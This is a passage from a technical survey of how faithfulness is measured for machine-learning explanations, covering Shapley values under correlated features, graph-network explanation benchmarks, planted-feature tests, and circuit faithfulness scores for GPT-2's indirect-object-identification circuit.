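The radiologist's marks are reasons for the correct answer h(x), while the attribution is meant to give the reasons for M(x). For surrogates, the two standards conflict only where the network is wrong, but for attributions they can conflict on every input. A network can reach the right answer for a reason nobody expected, so testing only on correct predictions doesn't solve the problem.

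Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human reasons is evidence only that an attribution is plausible. The comparison is still useful when researchers already have reason to trust the attribution method, since a poor match then suggests that the network has learned a shortcut. But a single comparison can't test both the network and the attribution method.

### Shapley values for correlated features

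The ambiguity remains even without the human marks. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found a related conflict in the Shapley value, one of the most popular attribution methods.

Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In machine learning, the players are the features and the proceeds are the model's output. Imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time, and noting how much the expected output changes when feature i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order:

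φ_i = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features revealed before i and v(S) is the expected output when only those features are known. The values add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output.

To calculate v(S), researchers have to assume something about the features that are still hidden, and there are two common choices.

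- Conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues call observational, use v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The hidden features take values typical of cases that match this one on S.
- Interventional Shapley values use v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the hidden features vary as they do in the whole population, regardless of the values in S. This deliberately breaks the correlation between known and hidden features.

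The choice makes no difference when the features are independent, but when they are correlated, it can determine whether a feature that the model ignores gets any credit.

For example, a model might predict a health risk as f(x) = 10x₁ + 0x₂, where x₁ is waist circumference and x₂ is body mass index (BMI), both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The model ignores BMI. In this example, the two measurements follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. For a person one standard deviation above average on both, the model outputs 10.

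| Known features | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Waist only | 10 | 10 |
| BMI only | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The two columns differ only when BMI alone is known. A person whose BMI is one standard deviation above average has, on average, a waist 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the conditional expectation of the output is 8. The interventional calculation ignores this correlation and gives 0.

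With two features there are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes.

- Interventional: waist gets ½[(10 − 0) + (10 − 0)] = 10, and BMI gets ½[(0 − 0) + (10 − 10)] = 0.
- Conditional: waist gets ½[(10 − 0) + (10 − 8)] = 6, and BMI gets ½[(8 − 0) + (10 − 10)] = 4.

If f(x) = βx₁ and the features have correlation ρ, the interventional values for x₁ and x₂ are βx₁ and 0, and the conditional values are β(x₁ − ρx₂/2) and βρx₂/2. When x₁ = x₂, the two conditional values become equal as ρ approaches 1, although the model uses only x₁.

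Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not BMI. BMI had conditional importance but no interventional importance, and including it in the calculation reduced the importance of the other features.

Critics of conditional values object that they can give credit to an irrelevant feature. Interventional values break the correlations between features, and their critics object that this requires running the model on impossible inputs, such as a person with a huge waist and a tiny BMI. Such inputs are harmless in a linear model, but a neural network isn't trained to behave sensibly on them. Chen and colleagues think that both kinds of value are legitimate and that the choice should depend on the application.

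They prefer interventional Shapley values for explaining a bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which applicants would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because some of the features selected by the conditional ranking barely affect the model.

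This result follows almost directly from the definition. For a linear model with coefficients β_i and feature means μ_i, the interventional value is β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is how much the output drops when x_i is set to its mean. This value is still the right quantity for a rejected applicant, because the bank's model determines the decision whether or not the model is correct.

For biology they prefer conditional values, because a biologist choosing genes for further experiments doesn't care which of several correlated genes the model happened to keep. They took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response, defined as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values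 recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional values, and both did better than a random order.

An Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated features, recovered more true genes than the Lasso when both used interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Researchers who want to learn about the data can therefore change the model and still use an attribution method that describes it accurately.

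"True to the data" is close to task faithfulness but not the same, because neither formula for v(S) contains the correct labels. Conditional values still explain the model's output, using correlations among the inputs. If the model has learned the wrong relationship, conditional values will spread credit for that relationship. They identify the true genes only to the extent that the model predicts the drug response well.

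### Model and phenomenon in graph networks

A graph neural network takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Its explanations are usually subgraphs made up of the nodes and edges that mattered most. Graphs are useful because researchers can build them around a known pattern, whereas ground-truth attributions for images and text are expensive to collect, as Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues note in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*.

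BA-Shapes, a popular benchmark, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The network classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The benchmark treats the whole house as the true explanation, but this is the designer's reason for the label, and the network might use something else to predict it.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) tested which parts of the house a trained network needed to make correct predictions. For the shoulder nodes, the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house did. An explanation that returns only the square could therefore describe the network perfectly and still score lower for omitting the triangle.

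High marks were no more reliable. For top nodes, a widely used method called GNNExplainer scored 0.98 out of 1 on ranking the edges of the house above other edges. Yet when Himmelhuber and colleagues cut its explanations down to the usual size and gave them to the network, the network changed its answer in 66% of cases. (The 0.98 is also flattering because almost all the edges lie outside the house, so a method gets credit for ranking many easy cases correctly.)

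Faber and colleagues made the general argument in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), which identified five pitfalls in benchmarks of this kind. For example, a graph may contain several sufficient reasons for the same label, and the network may use only one of them. An inaccurate network may not use the planted reason at all. Some planted explanations are so simple that a trivial method finds them without examining the network. Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks, infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems.

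Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, separate two purposes that such benchmarks mix: explaining the phenomenon (why the true label is what it is) and explaining the model (why the network made its prediction). To score an explanation, they run the network on the highlighted subgraph alone and compare its answer, E, with its original answer, M. The model-focused score counts a failure whenever E differs from M. The phenomenon-focused score counts a failure when exactly one of E and M is correct.

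The phenomenon-focused score uses the true labels but doesn't measure accuracy. If the network is wrong and the subgraph leads it to the correct answer, the explanation fails under both scores. If the network gives one wrong answer on the full graph and a different wrong answer on the subgraph, the explanation fails only under the model-focused score. When a task has two possible answers, each example has only one wrong answer, so the scores are identical and both measure agreement with the network.

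Amara and colleagues noticed that earlier papers tested explanations on right and wrong predictions together, which hides any difference between the two. When they separated them on five real datasets, most methods did worse on the wrong predictions. Only Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, could explain the wrong predictions.

A follow-up, *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023), compared how well explanations matched the planted truth with how well they scored on a standard faithfulness measure. On all but one of the datasets with a planted truth, that truth scored only about 0.5 out of 1 for faithfulness. On a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, an explanation that was the exact reverse of the truth scored highest.

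These results don't prove that the networks ignored the planted features. A subgraph on its own looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may misjudge it. For example, one network treated fragments that make a molecule toxic as more like non-toxic molecules. The faithfulness formula is also flawed because it tracks the probability of the true label, even when the network predicted a different one.

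Their remedy is to delete the edges that an explanation ranks highest, fine-tune the network on the reduced graphs and see how far its accuracy falls. By this measure, many popular methods did no better than choosing edges at random. Fine-tuning makes the reduced graphs familiar to the network but also changes it. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that uses only feature x₁. If a retrained model can reach the same accuracy with x₂, the test will wrongly indicate that x₁ didn't matter. Retraining therefore measures how much information the edges carry about the label, which is closer to explaining the phenomenon than to explaining the model.

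### Building data so that the reasons are known

Researchers can set up training so that they know in advance which features a network uses. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this by pasting objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of ten objects appears in each of ten scenes, with 1,000 images per pair.

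"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene, on the same 100,000 images. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell to chance and the scene network's didn't fall. A correct attribution should therefore give the object far more weight in the object network than in the scene network, regardless of what looks important to people. The paper tests attribution methods against this expectation and two related ones.

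- The gap between the two networks was largest for GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, and for TCAV, which scores whole concepts instead of pixels. Guided Backpropagation changed little between networks and kept highlighting the dog's edges.
- In the scene network, the pasted object should get less weight than the scenery it covers, because removing the object made the network more confident on 86.7% of the images it classified correctly. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best.
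- Yang and Kim also constructed dog-shaped patches that left a network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much more weight than the scenery it replaced, on over 80% of images.

The plain gradient did well on the last two tests but poorly on the first, so even with known features, no single method was best. Yang and Kim looked only for false positives, where a method highlights something unimportant. They also measured the first two expectations only on images that the networks classified correctly, to keep the networks' mistakes out of the results.

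In another experiment, Yang and Kim put dogs in only some of the scene classes, so that a dog was a clue to the scene. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore this clue, because the scenery alone is enough to identify the scene. Yang and Kim checked that removing the dog hurt accuracy more when the clue was more specific. This is evidence that the networks they trained used the clue, but the design doesn't guarantee that a network will.

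Zhou and colleagues make the planted feature necessary by making all the others uninformative. They keep each training label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so nothing in the original image can predict them. They then add a visible change, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images that now have the positive label. No network can expect to score above 50% without using the change. On a test set of 200 images, the chance of reaching 95% by luck is below one in 10⁴⁰.

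They trained 100 image classifiers in this way on pairs of similar bird species, and 70 of them reached over 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall in the altered region. This region includes the place where a watermark would have been, because its absence is a legitimate reason for a negative answer. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five methods. On average it put 69% of its weight in the altered region, which covered 40% of the image, so random weights would have scored 40%. SHAP did worse on fainter watermarks, which people are most likely to miss and most need help finding.

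The results for text were worse. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The networks had over 97% accuracy, so they must have relied on the articles. Their attention weights set how much each word contributed to the network's summary of the review, and researchers often treat such weights as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but got only 8.6% of the attention. A person who expected words about taste to matter might not have noticed a problem.

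Rationale models, which select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone, did much better and found the articles almost perfectly in most runs. But when the researchers added decoy articles unrelated to the label, the models often selected some of those too.

### What planted features leave open

These benchmarks still infer what the network uses from how well it performs. Zhou and colleagues know that their networks rely on the watermark only because the networks are nearly always right about the altered labels. The test therefore works best where M and h nearly match, and it provides little evidence about attributions for model errors. Amara and colleagues found that most methods did worse on those errors.

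High accuracy also shows which region a network uses, but not how the network uses it or which pixels within it matter. If the original features keep some of their predictive value, even the expected split of attribution becomes uncertain. With r = 0.8, the network could combine the watermark with the bird, and the watermark's share under Shapley's rules could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

The largest assumption is that a method that finds planted features will also find natural ones. A network trained on watermarked birds isn't the one people want to explain, and *Surrogate Fidelity* found in 2026 that two models with similar predictions can rely on different parts of the input. Yang and Kim claim only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a dry run of their attribution method on a network that must use a known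 feature before they trust it on the real one.

Recent work has reduced the gap between the models in which flaws are planted and the models people care about. In the 2026 audit of clinical prediction models, for example, auditors planted flaws in copies of the models they were auditing. However, auditors can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

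## Circuit scores that mix agreement with performance

Unlike an attribution, a circuit produces answers that researchers can score directly. The most common score compares the circuit with the network, but it does so by measuring how strongly each one's output favors the correct answer.

### The IOI circuit and its score

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Kevin Wang and four colleagues published in 2023 for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model completes a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Wang's team traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, "subject inhibition" heads steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Eight of the 26 are backups that mostly take over when researchers ablate the main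 name movers.

To test the circuit, the team ran GPT-2 on IOI sentences and mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, replacing their outputs with averages. These came from sentences with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The averages keep the information that a name should come next but not which name it is.

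Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the formula for the team's score. If D(x) is the logit difference on prompt x (the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's), then

faithfulness = (mean of D(x) for the circuit) / (mean of D(x) for the model) × 100%.

The IOI circuit scored 87%, so on its own it kept 87% of GPT-2's average preference for the correct name.

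The score depends on the correct answer through D(x), although it looks like a measure of model faithfulness because its denominator comes from the model. In the following invented example, the model gets the first three prompts right and the fourth wrong, so its last logit difference is negative.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Score | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
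| Model | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Circuit 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Circuit 2 | 10 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| Circuit 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 160% | 3 of 4 |

Circuit 1 gives the model's answer on every prompt but has the lowest score, because it is too confident in the model's one wrong answer. Circuit 2 has the same mean as the model because its large deviations from the model cancel out. It is wrong on a prompt that the model gets right, and right on the one that the model gets wrong. Circuit 3 is right on every prompt and scores 160%.

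Which circuit scores best therefore depends on how a researcher reads the score. Circuit 3 is best if higher is better, and circuit 2 is best if closer to 100% is better. Circuit 1 is not the best under either reading, although it is the only one a user could rely on to predict the model's answer on all four prompts.

### Definitions in use

Definitions of faithfulness in recent papers have the same ambiguity. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes faithfulness, in a single sentence, as the circuit's ability to perform the task in isolation and defines it as "the difference between the circuit's output and the model's original output". A circuit that always gave the correct answer would perform the task perfectly, but its output would differ from the model's wherever the model is wrong. The paper reports both KL divergence and task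 accuracy as measures of faithfulness.

It also gives a reason that some researchers prefer accuracy. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it can put too much emphasis on words unrelated to the task. This objection is fair, but researchers can also address it by counting how often the circuit and the model prefer the same one of the two names. This measure ignores the irrelevant words and doesn't require knowing which name is correct.

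Miller and colleagues also use both descriptions. In their abstract, they define faithfulness as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance, and in a later section they say they measure how similar the ablated model's output is to the full model's.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, define faithfulness as "the proportion of the full model's task performance explained by the circuit". They studied why models that take both images and text are less accurate on the image version of a task, such as counting objects in a picture instead of words in a list. They ranked the model's components by the absolute size of their effect, so a component that pushes towards a wrong answer could rank as high as one that helps. They then took the smallest circuit that scored over 80%. They set no upper limit, so a circuit that favours the correct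 answer much more strongly than the full model does would also pass.

Under the definition in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a circuit's logit difference must be close to the model's, so a score of 1 is perfect. The paper describes the goal as "high faithfulness". This goal agrees with the definition for circuits that score below 1 but conflicts with it above 1, where a higher score is further from the model. The paper reports near-perfect scores for circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on a test of singular and plural verbs.

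Other papers use accuracy alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that perform the same task, with a penalty for reusing connections. It found two for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96, or 4.1% of their distinct connections. Both chose the correct name on every test prompt. The paper calls such circuits faithful and concludes that one task can have many different mechanisms in the same model.

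The experiment shows that two very different subsets of GPT-2 can solve the task. It is weaker evidence that both describe what GPT-2 does, because accuracy doesn't measure whether either one reproduces the model's mistakes.

These differences may have attracted little attention because researchers usually choose tasks that the model does well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), for example, kept only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. The more accurate the model, the closer a circuit's accuracy must be to its agreement with the model. Logit differences have no such limit, so a circuit can double the model's preference for the correct name on every prompt, and score 200%, even if the model never makes a mistake.

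### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues tested how much the IOI circuit's 87% score depends on how researchers measure it. They kept the circuit fixed and changed the ablation.

- Wang's team had specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead gave substantially higher scores.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads but not when they ablated connections.
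- The circuit specifies the word positions at which each head matters. Ablating at every position, not only at those outside the circuit, consistently lowered the score.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the ablated model preferred the wrong name. The version closest to the original team's hypothesis, with individual connections and specific positions, had a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning. They think such scores would have made the original team much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

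Smaller choices also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages. It was also higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than when the other name did ("When Mary and John went to the store, John...").

The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang's team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave substantially higher results. In the example above, switching to this second method changes circuit 1's score from 80% to 150%, circuit 2's from 100% to −6%, and circuit 3's from 160% to 49%.

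The second method has one advantage for measuring model faithfulness. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" on a prompt changes the sign of both the circuit's logit difference and the model's, so their ratio stays the same. With two possible answers, the average of the ratios therefore doesn't depend on h. When there are more, h still determines which logits to compare, and the logit of the model's actual answer may not be among them. Nikankin and colleagues average the ratios, so their formula is closer to model faithfulness than their definition suggests.

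The ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's can become very large when the model's is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A few such scores can dominate an average, and extreme positive and negative scores can still cancel out.

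Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points across prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples, and that a good average can result partly from very high and very low scores cancelling out. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, which would have revealed the problem with circuit 2.

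They also argue that some of the variation isn't measurement error, because the ablation partly determines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact because the replacement value is identical, but zero ablation destroys it by setting the connection to zero. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

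An earlier evaluation had rated three circuit-finding algorithms imperfect on this transformer. The algorithms used resample ablation, but the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues applied the algorithms to individual connections and used a reference circuit that matched the ablation method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, zero ablation tests whether a circuit can work out both that a name comes next and which name it is, while mean ablation tests only the choice of name. Both tests are valid, but a score of 87% on the second doesn't apply to the first. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies that all used different ablation methods, so the faithfulness scores in those studies aren't comparable.

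### Separate scores for performance and distance

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the term "faithfulness" is overloaded. They found that researchers use it both to find the components that improve a model's performance on a task and to find all the components with a measurable effect on the task, including those that hurt performance. Many studies mix the two purposes, for example by searching for any influential component and then scoring the resulting circuit on performance. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure fits that description, at least by their own definition of the score.

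Mueller and colleagues consider both purposes valid and give each its own metric. They start from a version of the usual ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The subtraction makes f = 0 mean that the circuit does no better than nothing and f = 1 mean that it has the same logit difference as the model.

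A method for finding circuits usually ranks connections by importance, and researchers choose how many to keep. To avoid depending on that choice, the benchmark calculates f for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and finds an area under or around the resulting curve. If k is the proportion of connections kept, then

- circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f dk, from k = 0 to 1. Higher is better.
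- circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, over the same range. Zero is best.

A circuit with f = 1.5 adds to CPR, but CMD penalises it as much as one with f = 0.5.

The benchmark also selects different circuits for each metric. For CPR, it keeps the connections with the highest scores, which are the ones that most increase the preference for the correct answer. For CMD, it keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores, including those that strongly favour the wrong answer. A circuit chosen for CPR can therefore leave out the parts of the network that weaken the model's preference for the correct answer or cause errors, and the circuit's preference for the correct answer can then exceed the model's.

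Multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects show how far the two metrics can disagree. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that answers 92% of the questions correctly.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |
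| EAP with mean ablation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how the logit difference would change if a connection carried its value from another input. NAP does the same for individual neurons, and the IG versions average the gradient over several intermediate points to improve the estimate. NAP-IG has the best CPR, but EAP has the best CMD, and NAP-IG's CMD is more than three times as high. When EAP uses mean ablation to find circuits, it does worse than random on CPR but far better than random on CMD.

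The public test set has only 50 of these questions, so the small differences may be noise. The large ones also appear on a second set of 50, where NAP-IG scored 1.84 and 0.33 and EAP scored 1.06 and 0.12.

The highest CPR in the benchmark's main results is 3.20, for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI with Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. Measured relative to the empty circuit and averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits' preference for the correct name was more than three times as strong as the model's. Nobody would call a surrogate faithful if it were that far from its network. Yet the same method's CMD on the same task is 0.04, which is close to perfect.

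Both numbers can't describe the same circuits. The area between f and 1 is at least as large as the difference between the average of f and 1, so for any single set of circuits

CMD ≥ |1 − CPR|.

The circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must therefore have a CMD of at least 2.2. The CMD of 0.04 belongs to the other set, which the benchmark selected by absolute score. No circuits can both outperform the model and closely match it, but a reader who saw only the two numbers might think the method had found some that do.

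Uniform gradient sampling, a method that learns which connections to keep by minimising the KL divergence from the full model, fits this pattern. On IOI with GPT-2, its CMD of 0.03 is close to the best score of 0.02, but its CPR of 0.97 is well below the best score of 2.30. Mueller and colleagues say the lower CPR is unsurprising, since the method is meant to preserve the model's behaviour rather than find only helpful components.

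In the shared task that Arad and colleagues ran on this benchmark later in 2025, different teams again did best on each metric. One team combined the scores of several existing methods and got the strongest CPR results, including 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2. Another team, which got especially strong CMD results, discarded connections whose effect changed from positive to negative between samples of the data. It then chose some of the remaining connections for their positive effect and others for the size of their effect, regardless of sign.

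CMD is much closer to model faithfulness than CPR, but it gives little weight to small circuits. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, half of the weight goes to circuits that contain at least half the model's connections. If a method's circuits did nothing useful at sizes up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.014, even though it failed on the smallest circuits, which people have the best chance of understanding.

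CMD still depends on the correct answer. Arad and colleagues interpret a CMD of zero to mean that the circuits and the model prefer that answer equally strongly. CMD compares averages, because it takes the absolute value only after f has combined the prompts. In the invented example, Circuit 2 would have f = 1 (if the empty circuit has no preference) and add nothing to the distance, even though its answer differs from the model's on half the prompts.

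A small change to the formula would fix this for tasks with two possible answers. Researchers can take the absolute difference between the circuit's logit difference and the model's on each prompt, then average these distances. Deviations then can't cancel, and swapping the labels has no effect because it reverses the sign of both logit differences. Circuit 1 has the smallest average distance, 0.5, followed by circuit 3 with 1.5 and circuit 2 with 3.5. The average can still hide a few badly matched prompts, so researchers also need to check individual errors.

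### Circuits that outperform their model

A circuit with a larger logit difference than its model may just be more confident in the same answers, but sometimes it also gets more answers right. One example comes from a 2026 experiment in which the researcher measured both accuracy and KL divergence.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) aims for circuits small enough to check exhaustively. It trains the model in three-step rounds to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, instead of searching a fixed model for a circuit.

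1. The procedure ranks the remaining connections by importance and cuts the weakest, at first 30% of them. A cut connection carries its value from a matched prompt with a different correct answer.
2. It trains a small set of added weights so that what remains reproduces the original model's output probabilities. The original weights stay fixed.
3. It keeps the cut if accuracy on the task is within 0.05 of the full model's and general language ability hasn't fallen too far. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries a smaller cut.

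The second step uses model faithfulness and the third uses task faithfulness. Senthil Kumar deliberately avoided training on correct answers, because the added weights could then have relearned the task through whatever connections were left, and the circuit would no longer describe the original computation. But he calls a circuit faithful if it passes the accuracy test, which sets only a minimum, so a circuit that corrected all the model's errors would also pass.

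He ran this on eight models and four tasks, three times for each combination. One task was subject-verb agreement with a distracting noun in between, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", where the model has to ignore "cabinet". These are the median results on test data.

| Task | Original model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.048 |
| Repeated words | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.081 |
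| Function documentation | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.089 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.764 | 0.777 | 0.254 |

The circuits' median accuracy is higher than the models' on agreement and lower on the other three tasks. But agreement is also the task on which the circuits' output probabilities differ most from the full model's, as measured by KL divergence.

The KL divergence here is measured from the retrained model with all its connections, so the added weights don't explain the difference. Senthil Kumar suggests that cutting connections can remove distracting pathways outside the circuit, and gives the same explanation for circuits whose normalised logit difference (the quantity f above) exceeds 1. In the agreement task, such a pathway might carry information about the nearer noun. A circuit without it would predict the right verb more often but would not show why the full model predicts the wrong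 one.

The difference in accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points between medians over 24 runs, so it doesn't show that every circuit beat its model. Accuracy alone also doesn't determine agreement, since a model at 76.4% and a circuit at 77.7% could give the same answer on anywhere from 54% to 99% of prompts.

An earlier set of runs, which treated each attention layer as a single component, compared the circuits with the original models more directly. On the agreement task with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the circuit's f was 1.06, which suggests a near-perfect match, but the circuit chose the same verb as the original model on only 78% of the test sentences. With Qwen3-1.7B, f was 1.08 and the two chose the same verb on 80%. Retraining may account for some of those disagreements, because the original model is the one from before the weights were added. Either way, predicting the original model's choice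 of verb from these circuits would give the wrong answer about one time in five.

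## Circuits on inputs the model gets wrong

When a model rarely makes mistakes, a circuit's average score over all prompts barely reflects whether it reproduces those mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues scored circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Circuits with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures reproduced almost all of the model's right answers but missed most of its errors.

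### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the full model's top-scoring answer was correct, and kept this division fixed while they varied the circuit, its size and the ablation. They measured correct agreement in one group and error agreement in the other. They used the intended function h only to assign prompts to groups. In both groups, the circuit has to match M(x).

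On indirect object identification (IOI), the researchers scored each circuit on all 884 prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong and a sample of 10,000 that it got right, then weighted the results to represent the full 100,000 prompts.

GPT-2 gets only 0.884% of these prompts wrong, so a circuit that agrees with it on 99% of them could reproduce anywhere from none to all of GPT-2's errors.

Small test sets make this worse. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the published IOI circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2, right or wrong, 99.00% of the time, but they tested it on only 100 prompts. If GPT-2 also gets 0.884% of prompts like theirs wrong, there was a 41% chance that it made no errors on those 100.

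Zhang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit that Wang's team had found by hand and circuits from three automated methods, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC removes a connection if doing so increases the average KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. Under mean ablation, these circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

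The hand-built circuit has a normalised score of 0.956, where 1 means that it prefers the correct name as strongly as the model does. Its error agreement is 15.2%. IOI has only two candidate answers, so the circuit chose the correct name on the other 84.8% of GPT-2's errors, or about 750 prompts. The circuit therefore predicts these errors less well than choosing names at random, which would reproduce about half of them.

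The automated methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, both used the KL divergence from the model's probabilities, which doesn't involve h, so they didn't favor correct answers. But they averaged it over 13,000 prompts, of which the model got only 135 wrong, so a circuit could score well by matching the model on the other 12,865. KL divergence can also increase only slightly when a circuit reverses the model's choice between two names with nearly equal probabilities.

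Circuits also failed to reproduce errors on tasks where the model makes many more of them. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and Gemma-2 2B got 237 of the 586 test questions wrong. Its circuits had a performance ratio (CPR) of 1.00 and a distance from the model (CMD) of 0.05, both close to perfect, but they reproduced a smaller share of its errors than of its right answers. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a circuit with about 2% of the connections gave the model's answer on 59.3% of the questions the model got right and 38.5% of those it got wrong. These questions usually have four options, so 38.5% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing.

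### Rare errors, close calls and output bias

Zhang and colleagues tested three less interesting explanations for these gaps. The circuits may fail to reproduce the model's errors because the discovery data contained so few of them, or because the model often prefers the wrong answer only slightly, so any small disturbance can flip its choice. A circuit may also be missing only a constant push towards the wrong answer.

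To test the effect of their rarity, they gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's KL divergence. On IOI, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also ran ACDC on 500 errors and 500 successes, which gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

The rarity of errors is therefore part of the explanation. At these rates, though, reweighting to correct for it would recover about 245 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts but lose about 7,600 right answers. Rarity can't explain the Gemma result, because errors made up 38.4% of the questions used to find those circuits.

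To test whether close calls explained the gap, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with prompts that the model got right by nearly the same margin, within 0.1 logits. The margin is the difference between the model's two highest candidate scores. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors and 3,534 of the 3,536 errors on the function documentation ("docstring") task. If small margins were the only cause of the gap, a disturbance would flip right and wrong answers about equally often, and the gap would disappear in the matched pairs.

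Each cell in this table gives correct agreement followed by error agreement on the matched prompts.

| Task and circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
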